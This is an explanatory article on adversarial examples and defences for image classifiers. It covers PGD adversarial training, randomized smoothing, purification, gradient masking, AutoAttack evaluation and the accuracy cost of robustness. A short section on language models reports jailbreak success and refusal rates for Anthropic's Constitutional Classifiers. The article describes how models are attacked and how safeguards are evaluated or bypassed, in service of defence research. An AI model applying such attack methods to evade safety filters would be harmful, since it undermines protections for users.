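# The accuracy cost of defending machine-learning models against adversarial examples, and its link to explainability

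## Adversarial examples, defences and the two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The idea is older than modern neural networks. In 2004 researchers pointed out that spammers could get past simple email filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Since about 2014 much of the work has concerned image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Of the many defences researchers have proposed, adversarial training has held up best. It makes a classifier harder to fool, but usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. It sometimes also makes the model's decisions easier for people to understand.

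The best-known illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers started with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static. The photograph looked unchanged to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. To make the pattern, the researchers computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moved the value in that direction by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

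Goodfellow and his co-authors used mostly arithmetic to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. Take a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. With weights averaging 0.01 (an invented figure) and a change of 0.007 to each value, the total rises by more than 10. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear like this model, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

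### What the attacker may change

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make. Some limit is necessary, since an attacker with none could simply swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. Most work on image classifiers treats the image as a long list of numbers x and the attacker's change as a second list δ of the same length, and then caps the size of δ. The cap is the perturbation budget, ε. Two ways of measuring size, which mathematicians call norms, dominate the field:

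- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Every number in the image may move, as long as none moves further than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares and take the root. The attacker may spend the budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so they express budgets as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 3,072 values, and the attacker can change all of them at once.

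Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8. The customary ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is half that, 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps, as the customary ℓ∞ budget allows, produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. The two customary budgets are therefore far from equally severe, and results under one are not comparable with results under the other.

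Most studies also assume a white-box attacker, who has a full copy of the model. Real attackers have other options, such as rotating a picture or putting tape on a road sign, and passing a norm-bounded test is little evidence that a model can resist them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

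### Two risks

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights, the many internal numbers written together as θ, to lower a loss L, a score for how wrong the model is about one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The average loss over all the images and labels (x, y) that the model might meet is the risk. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, contrast two versions of it, where E stands for the average and Δ for the set of permitted changes:

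| Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| E [ L(x, y; θ) ] | E [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ] |
| Average loss on images as they come | Average loss after the worst permitted change to each image |

An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so a model's adversarial risk is never lower than its ordinary risk. Standard training, which uses only unaltered data, lowers the ordinary risk. The weights that minimise ordinary risk may not minimise adversarial risk, and the dispute over the accuracy cost is about why the two sets of weights differ and whether they have to.

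### Adversarial training, step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to train on the right-hand quantity directly. That turns training into a min-max problem: a search for the worst change to each image sits inside a search for the best weights. The inner search uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name it climbs, since it is looking for a higher loss.) With the attack settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used on CIFAR-10, one round of the basic procedure goes like this:

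1. Take a batch of training images and add to each a random change within the budget of 8/255.
2. Compute how the loss responds to a small rise in each pixel value, and move every value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken ten steps.
5. Keep the original labels, and update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
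6. Take the next batch and search afresh, because the weights have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer be the worst ones.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 replace δ by proj( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y; θ)) ), where α is the step of 2/255, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and proj pulls the result back within bounds. Suppose the search starts at 123 for the pixel whose original red value is 120, and the loss keeps rising as the red value increases. The next three steps raise the value to 125, 127 and 129. The limit is 128, so the projection returns the value to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

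Step 5 treats the worst change as fixed when it updates the weights, even though that change depends on them. Danskin's theorem allows this for smooth functions and exact maxima, but neural networks trained with PGD meet neither condition. Mądry and his co-authors relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst change that a gradient-based search can find, but it does not rule out an isolated, much worse one.

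The method needs much more computation than standard training because of its inner search. Each of the ten search steps runs the images forward through the network and sends gradients back to the pixels. The usual training pass follows, so a crude count gives eleven passes instead of one. A search step can skip the gradients for the weights, so it takes somewhat less computation than a full training pass. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training iteration takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

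A single large step would take far less computation, and adversarial training began that way. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed one-step adversarial examples into training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Errors on ordinary digits also fell slightly. But a network can learn to resist only the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on reducing the computation that training needs, shows how abrupt the failure can be. With one-step training from a random start, a small CIFAR-10 network classified 43.17% of test images correctly under attack at a budget of 8/255, but 0.00% at 12/255. Some modified one-step methods avoid this collapse, including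 N-FGSM, which reached 30.32% at the larger budget. A ten-step search nevertheless remains common practice on CIFAR-10.

### Other defences

Randomized smoothing labels an image by making many copies, adding fresh random noise to each, running the classifier on all of them and returning the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change below a certain ℓ2 size can overturn the vote, and that this size grows with the noise level and with the margin of the winning label. The guarantee covers every attack within that size, including those not yet invented. Because the system estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty. The noise also obscures the image, so smoothing itself reduces accuracy.

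Purification cleans the image before it reaches the classifier. DiffPure, as described in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), adds a little noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct a clean version. The reconstruction takes dozens of steps, and *ADBM* (2024) describes this computation as a serious obstacle to practical use. Early tests also overstated the method's robustness, which a stricter evaluation cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) put at around 46.84%. In *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion purifiers score 0.0% against an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and does not keep to the usual norm limits.

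Detectors are designed to flag suspicious inputs rather than classify them correctly. Some do this by checking explanations of the model's decisions for warning signs, as *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) proposes. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that the field's standard test attack produces at a perturbation size of 8/255. However, that attack isn't designed to evade detection. An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both the detector and the classifier, and by 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had bypassed ten detectors.

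### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. An image that the model mislabels without an attack counts against both, so a model's robust accuracy never exceeds its clean accuracy. But one model can have higher robust accuracy than another and lower clean accuracy. The counts below are invented and refer to 1,000 test images.

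| | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the unaltered image | 50 | 130 |
| Right at first, wrong under attack | 940 | 370 |
| Right even under attack | 10 | 500 |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 87% |
| Robust accuracy | 1% | 50% |

Here the defence gains 49 percentage points of robust accuracy and loses 8 points of clean accuracy. Those 8 points are the accuracy cost, which is the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended model minus that of the defended one. The gap between the defended model's clean and robust accuracy, 37 points in this example, measures how vulnerable the model still is, but is easily mistaken for the cost. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, complains that papers on defences almost always report the defended model's two figures without the undefended baseline, so readers cannot work out the cost.

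### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Researchers measure clean accuracy by counting the images a model classifies correctly. Measuring true robust accuracy would require ruling out every permitted change to every image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical at useful sizes. Researchers therefore attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed, so the published figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For example, the same CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%, scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty.

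Some defences unintentionally make the bound very loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a simple case in which a model's probability for the correct label is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. Such effects are called gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) explains that the defence hides the gradients without removing the weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks bypassed over 50 defences from leading conferences.

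Faulty attack software can also make a model look much more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close each came to the best result that all the attacks together achieved. The same attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to reduce this kind of variation, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients, which helps against gradient masking. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.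 When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and the perturbation budgets, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Where an outside attack beats AutoAttack, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy. Its rules exclude models that have zero gradients, involve randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard attack tests them reliably. Smoothing and diffusion purification both rely on randomness,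 so the leaderboard in effect ranks adversarially trained models.

### Input gradients, saliency maps and two meanings of a good explanation

The gradient that guides the attack in step 2 can also be used to explain the model's decisions. An input gradient measures how the model's output, or its loss, changes with each input value. Plotting the gradient with the most influential pixels brightest produces a saliency map, an image that shows which parts of the input most affect the decision. Many other methods for making saliency maps start from the same gradient.

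A saliency map is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it correctly shows what the model does. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a map that highlights the hull would look right to most people but misrepresent the model. A map that highlights the waves would look like a mistake, but it would accurately show the developer what the classifier relies on. Researchers can test plausibility by comparing the map with regions that people have marked as important. They can test faithfulness by altering the highlighted pixels and checking whether the output changes more than it does after an equal change elsewhere in the image.

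An input gradient is faithful only for very small changes to the image and can mislead about larger ones. The model whose probabilities round to 1 would produce a blank map, even though its decisions depend on the pixels. An ugly map can still be correct. GoogLeNet responded to a pattern that looks like static, and a faithful map of its decision on the panda would have to show that.

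## How much accuracy current defences cost

Published defences for image classifiers reduce clean accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the threat model. These averages come from VanillaBench, which Bunzel released in July 2026 to supply the undefended baselines that papers on defences leave out. Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 defended models from four RobustBench tracks (a track is one dataset with one perturbation budget) with that of undefended models on the same data. The best recent models lose less accuracy than the average.

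### Why the baseline changes the answer

Bunzel compared each defended model with several undefended ones. The mean accuracy cost, in percentage points, depends heavily on which of them serves as the baseline:

| Track | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Cost against best undefended model | Against median undefended model | Against same or similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
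|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The best and median accuracies for undefended models come from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published models by accuracy. The best models there reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Much of their lead comes from newer architectures and outside training data. CoCa, the ImageNet leader, was trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. The accuracy gap between a defended model and CoCa therefore reflects the defended model's smaller network and smaller training set as well as its defence. The median isn't a much better baseline, because the ImageNet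 ranking includes models trained on only one or a few examples of each class, and its accuracies run from 38.1% to 91.0%.

Comparing each defended model with the CIFAR-10 accuracy record from its year of publication reduces the mean accuracy loss on the ℓ∞ track only from 12.0 to 11.9 points. The record has been 99.5% since 2020, so most of the defended models are still compared with that figure.

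Someone deciding whether to defend a particular classifier needs to know how accurate the same network is after standard training. Bunzel could find that figure for only 90 of the models. For another 94, he used the published accuracy of a related architecture. For example, his baseline for WideResNet-70-16, a very large network common in this field, is the accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

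Some of Bunzel's substitute baselines for CIFAR-100 look wrong because they seem to use a CIFAR-10 figure. He lists one defended WideResNet-70-16, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its baseline. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly what he lists for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. His tables give an undefended WideResNet-28-10 only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest drop in the same column, 34.48 points, implies the same 95.34% baseline for another WideResNet-70-16, which has 60.86% clean accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100. The mean drop of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high, and 14.0 is the safer figure, although it is based on only ten models.

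Even the exact matches leave some room for error, because Bunzel took the undefended accuracies from other people's training runs. He uses 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while the RobustBench leaderboard lists one at 94.78%. Using the RobustBench figure would reduce the accuracy loss by 1.2 points. On ImageNet, he chose models trained with the original published recipes over newer versions trained with better ones, which makes the loss smaller by lowering the baseline. He also counts all 30 ImageNet models as exact matches, although some have a modified first stage.

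The sample of defended models is also uneven. Four of the 98 models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Leaving them out would lower the mean clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. A small five-layer network has 44.73% clean accuracy, which is 54.77 points below the best undefended model and the largest gap on the track. Much of that gap must come from the network's size.

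The Papers with Code rankings have only 20 to 22 entries for each CIFAR dataset, and the company Hugging Face has since trimmed them, so a single entry can shift the median. Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict his tables. One caption puts every defended CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give a mean of 87.5%. The tables agree with the leaderboard.

### Models that beat their baseline

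Bunzel counts two defended models that are more accurate on ordinary images than their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. His figures contain at least one more, a WideResNet-70-16 on the ℓ2 track with a margin of 0.17. Both ℓ2 margins use a smaller model, WideResNet-40-8, as a stand-in for the baseline. A WideResNet-70-16 with standard training would probably be more accurate than the stand-in, and an improvement of half a point would eliminate either margin. The defended models also had training images that the baseline lacked. These cases are weak evidence that models can be made robust without losing accuracy, though they suggest that the loss at the usual ℓ2 budget has become small.

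### The most robust models today

Judged by AutoAttack alone, the most robust models in VanillaBench use MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to a network after adversarial training. The best of them has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and 78.80% and 62.12% on ImageNet. An attack adapted to the filtering step later cut the CIFAR-10 robust accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench's PyPI page now lists the ImageNet model's robust accuracy as 58.92%. MeanSparse models no longer lead any of the four tracks.

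No entry on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard dates from after 2024. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported better results on three tracks in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer on real images and 50 million synthetic ones. This type of network divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another.

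| Track | RobustBench leader: clean | RobustBench leader: robust | Wu and colleagues: clean | Wu and colleagues: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | – | – |

The transformer would probably score higher than its 95.76% on CIFAR-10 without the defence, so the defence probably has an accuracy cost even though the transformer beats the leaderboard's undefended WideResNet (94.78%). Wu and colleagues give no undefended baseline, but the best undefended model of any kind reaches 99.5%, so the cost is unlikely to exceed 3.7 points. The same reasoning gives likely upper limits of about 2.5 points under ℓ2 and 13.6 on CIFAR-100. The transformer's robust accuracies come from AutoAttack alone,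 and the experience with MeanSparse is a reason to treat them as provisional.

The more robust models on the leaderboard tend to have higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track average 93.65% clean accuracy, against 87.49% for all 98. This doesn't refute the trade-off, because the top models are mostly larger and trained on more images, which improves both clean and robust accuracy. To measure how much a defence reduces clean accuracy, one has to keep the network and the data fixed and change only the defence.

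### How the cost has changed

Bunzel also averaged the clean accuracy of defended models by year of publication and compared it with that of the best undefended model to date. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Year | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞: defended mean | Best undefended | Gap | ImageNet: defended mean | Best undefended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 93.57% | 6.4 | – | 80.62% | – |
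| 2019 | 86.99% | 99.37% | 12.4 | 62.56% | 87.54% | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 99.50% | 14.9 | 60.25% | 90.20% | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 99.50% | 11.1 | – | 90.20% | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 99.50% | 12.0 | 72.64% | 91.00% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 99.50% | 6.3 | 75.88% | 91.00% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 99.50% | 8.1 | 77.35% | 91.00% | 13.7 |

The gap on ImageNet has more than halved since 2020. The CIFAR-10 series is harder to interpret. Its 2018 entry is a single model, from Mądry and colleagues, and the gap doubled a year later because undefended models improved. The apparent setback in 2024 comes from three of that year's ten models, which were trained without synthetic images and scored between 85% and 87%. The other seven average 93.7%.

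Following a single architecture gives a cleaner comparison. In 2019, a defended WideResNet-28-10 had 87.11% clean and 54.92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. By 2023, the same architecture, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy relative to the leaderboard's undefended version fell from 7.7 points to 2.3. On CIFAR-100, the loss for this architecture fell from 21.5 points in 2019 to 6.9 in 2024, using Bunzel's baseline of 80.75%, while robust accuracy rose from 28.42% to 39.18%. The real reductions in loss are probably somewhat smaller, since the undefended baselines were not trained with the synthetic images and might have improved with them too.

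### Larger budgets cost more

The accuracy cost also depends on how large a change the model has to withstand. Salman and colleagues, in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), trained the same network, a ResNet-50, at a series of ℓ∞ budgets. Without a defence it classified about 76% of ImageNet test images correctly. The other figures, also rounded, were:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost |
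|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 74% | 2 points |
| 1/255 | 72% | 4 points |
| 2/255 | 69% | 7 points |
| 4/255 | 64% | 12 points |
| 8/255 | 55% | 21 points |

Each doubling of the budget nearly doubles the accuracy loss. These models are old and the loss has shrunk since, but newer work finds the same pattern at small budgets. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times at each of several budgets. With a small budget, its clean accuracy was comparable to that of standard training, and the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness appeared as the budget grew.

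The leaderboards show a similar effect between threat models. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with one method on 50 million synthetic images has 95.54% clean accuracy with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 93.25% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ∞ budget is more severe, so the model has to ignore more of the image's detail.

Robustness also falls as the attacker's budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a small CIFAR-10 network trained with the one-step method N-FGSM has a robust accuracy of 44.43% at 8/255, 19.06% at 16/255 and 6.78% at 32/255. At 32/255 the network does worse than a program that always answers "ship", which would be right on 10% of the test images under any attack. An attacker with this budget can change every pixel value by up to an eighth of the full range in either direction, and N-FGSM, which takes little compute,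 protects poorly against changes that large.

### What a guarantee costs

The robust accuracies above are only upper bounds, whereas randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies, gives a guaranteed lower bound. For two classes, the ℓ2 radius that Cohen and colleagues proved safe is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each pixel value, and p is the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so noise of σ = 0.5 guarantees a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At p = 0.5 the two labels are tied, so the radius is zero. The formula also holds for more than two classes if all the losing labels are counted as one.

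The formula comes from a worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to 90% of the noisy copies, the easiest to overturn has a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. Only the noise along that path then matters, and it follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. For 90% of the copies to fall on the winning label's side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the image, so the attacker has to push the image that far to bring the vote to a tie.

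More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 is very heavy. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its typical ℓ2 size is about 28, more than 40 times the change of 0.64 that it guards against. The noise hides fine detail, so pictures that differ mainly in such detail become hard to tell apart. In the original ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, a ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. An undefended ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by roughly 9, 19 and 32 points.

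Using less noise limits the radius that can be certified. To certify a radius of 0.5, the winning label needs 84% of the vote with σ = 0.5, but 98% with σ = 0.25. Sampling also caps the radius, because the system can only estimate the vote. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the system can be 99.9% confident only that the label's true share of the vote exceeds about 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, this means no image can have a certified radius of 1, however easy it is to recognise.

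Better classifiers have also reduced this loss of accuracy. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before a large pretrained classifier labelled it. At σ = 0.25, their system had 82.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet, about 6 percentage points below the same classifier without smoothing. It was provably correct on 71% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' system.

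Guarantees under ℓ∞ have reduced accuracy more. The five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy is on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard because its makers could prove a robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Mądry's 2018 model has nearly twice the clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under attack, but has no guarantee.

### Some classes lose much more than others

An average drop in accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on each class. It had 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy on automobiles, but 65% and 17% on cats. Undefended models are also less accurate on cats, because cats look much like dogs at 32 by 32 pixels, but Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training made such disparities much worse.

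They explained the effect with two classes, one of which varies more than the other. A version with a single measurement and invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose one class is tightly grouped around −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is spread around +1, with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier chooses one cut-off and assigns everything above it to the spread-out class. Without an attacker, the cut-off that makes the fewest errors is 0.24. If an attacker may shift any measurement by 0.5, the best cut-off moves to 0.68. The error rates on unaltered inputs then change as follows:

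| | Cut-off for ordinary inputs | Cut-off for attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the tight class | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| Errors in the spread-out class | 35.2% | 43.7% |
| Average | 23.0% | 24.2% |

Average accuracy without attacks falls by only 1.2 points, but the spread-out class loses 8.5 while the tight class gains 6.2. Many members of the tight class sit just below the old cut-off, where a small change could push them across, so moving the cut-off away from them prevents many successful attacks. The spread-out class has fewer members near any one point, so under attack it loses less from the move than the tight class gains. The classifier minimises total errors under attack, and that objective doesn't require equal accuracy across classes.

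A developer therefore needs to know the accuracy loss for each class as well as the average. If the hard class is pedestrians or tumours, an average loss of 2 points could hide an unacceptable loss on that class. VanillaBench and the RobustBench leaderboards give only averages.

### Language models

A language model can respond to a request in many acceptable ways, so no single measure is equivalent to clean accuracy. Defending the model can weaken its performance on ordinary tasks or make it refuse harmless requests. Adding a separate filter mostly increases refusals and computation, whereas retraining the model can also weaken its other abilities.

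In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's answers, chiefly for help with weapons capable of mass casualties. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, a later version cut the share of adversarial prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 redesign, lowered the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%.

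These losses are far smaller than those for image classifiers, but filtering requests is easier in one respect. Few ordinary requests come near the forbidden subjects, so a filter can be strict about those subjects without affecting most users, although a chemistry teacher or a virologist will meet more refusals than the average suggests. An image classifier defended at 8/255 has to resist changes to every picture it receives, including the many that were already hard to classify.

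## Useful patterns that a small perturbation can reverse

The best-known argument that defending a classifier must reduce its accuracy comes from Tsipras and colleagues. Some patterns in data help a classifier find the right answer but are so faint that a small perturbation reverses them. A classifier that ignores these patterns is harder to fool but less accurate than one that uses them. Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple task and proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and hard to fool on it.

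### A task with an unavoidable cost

The task has two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- The first feature equals the label with probability p, and otherwise equals the opposite label.
- Each of the other d features is the label times a small number η, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the first feature is strong, since a classifier that repeats it is right 95% of the time. The other features are weak, and the sign of any one of them matches the label only 54% of the time. But averaging all 900 reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √900 = 30, to 0.033, while the mean stays at 0.1 or −0.1. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

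When the label is +1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can lower every weak feature by 0.2. Their average then centres on −0.1 instead of 0.1 and is positive only 0.13% of the time. The same budget can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
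| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Bayes classifier (the best possible mix of both) | 99.95% | at most 0.6% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier on this task. If the attacker's budget is at least 2η and the classifier's clean error is δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

p / (1 − p) × δ.

For p = 0.95, the factor is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves.

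The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. When the label is +1 and the strong feature is correct, the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of class −1. Some ordinary inputs also have a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1, but their true label is −1 because their strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so if it follows the strong feature, it is right on the attacked input and wrong on the ordinary one.

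Let v be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when the two kinds disagree, and u the probability that it answers against both when they agree. Then

clean error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

robust accuracy ≤ (1 − p)·u + p·v

With p = 0.95, raising v by one percentage point adds 0.05 points of clean error and 0.95 points of robust accuracy, 19 times as much. Raising u by the same amount adds 0.95 points of clean error and only 0.05 points of robust accuracy, so it is never worthwhile.

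The limit applies to every classifier, so more data cannot help here. With more training examples, a learner can estimate the distribution more precisely, and standard training comes closer to the Bayes classifier, which has almost no robust accuracy.

The result depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong and on the budget being large enough to reverse the weak features. If p were 1, a classifier could use the strong feature alone and lose no accuracy. At a budget of 0.05, a classifier that gives the weak features half the weight they have in the Bayes classifier has 99.89% clean accuracy and about 98% robust accuracy, so the defense lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

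This fits the finding that real image networks lose little accuracy at small perturbation budgets. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and a loss of about 2 percentage points at 0.3.

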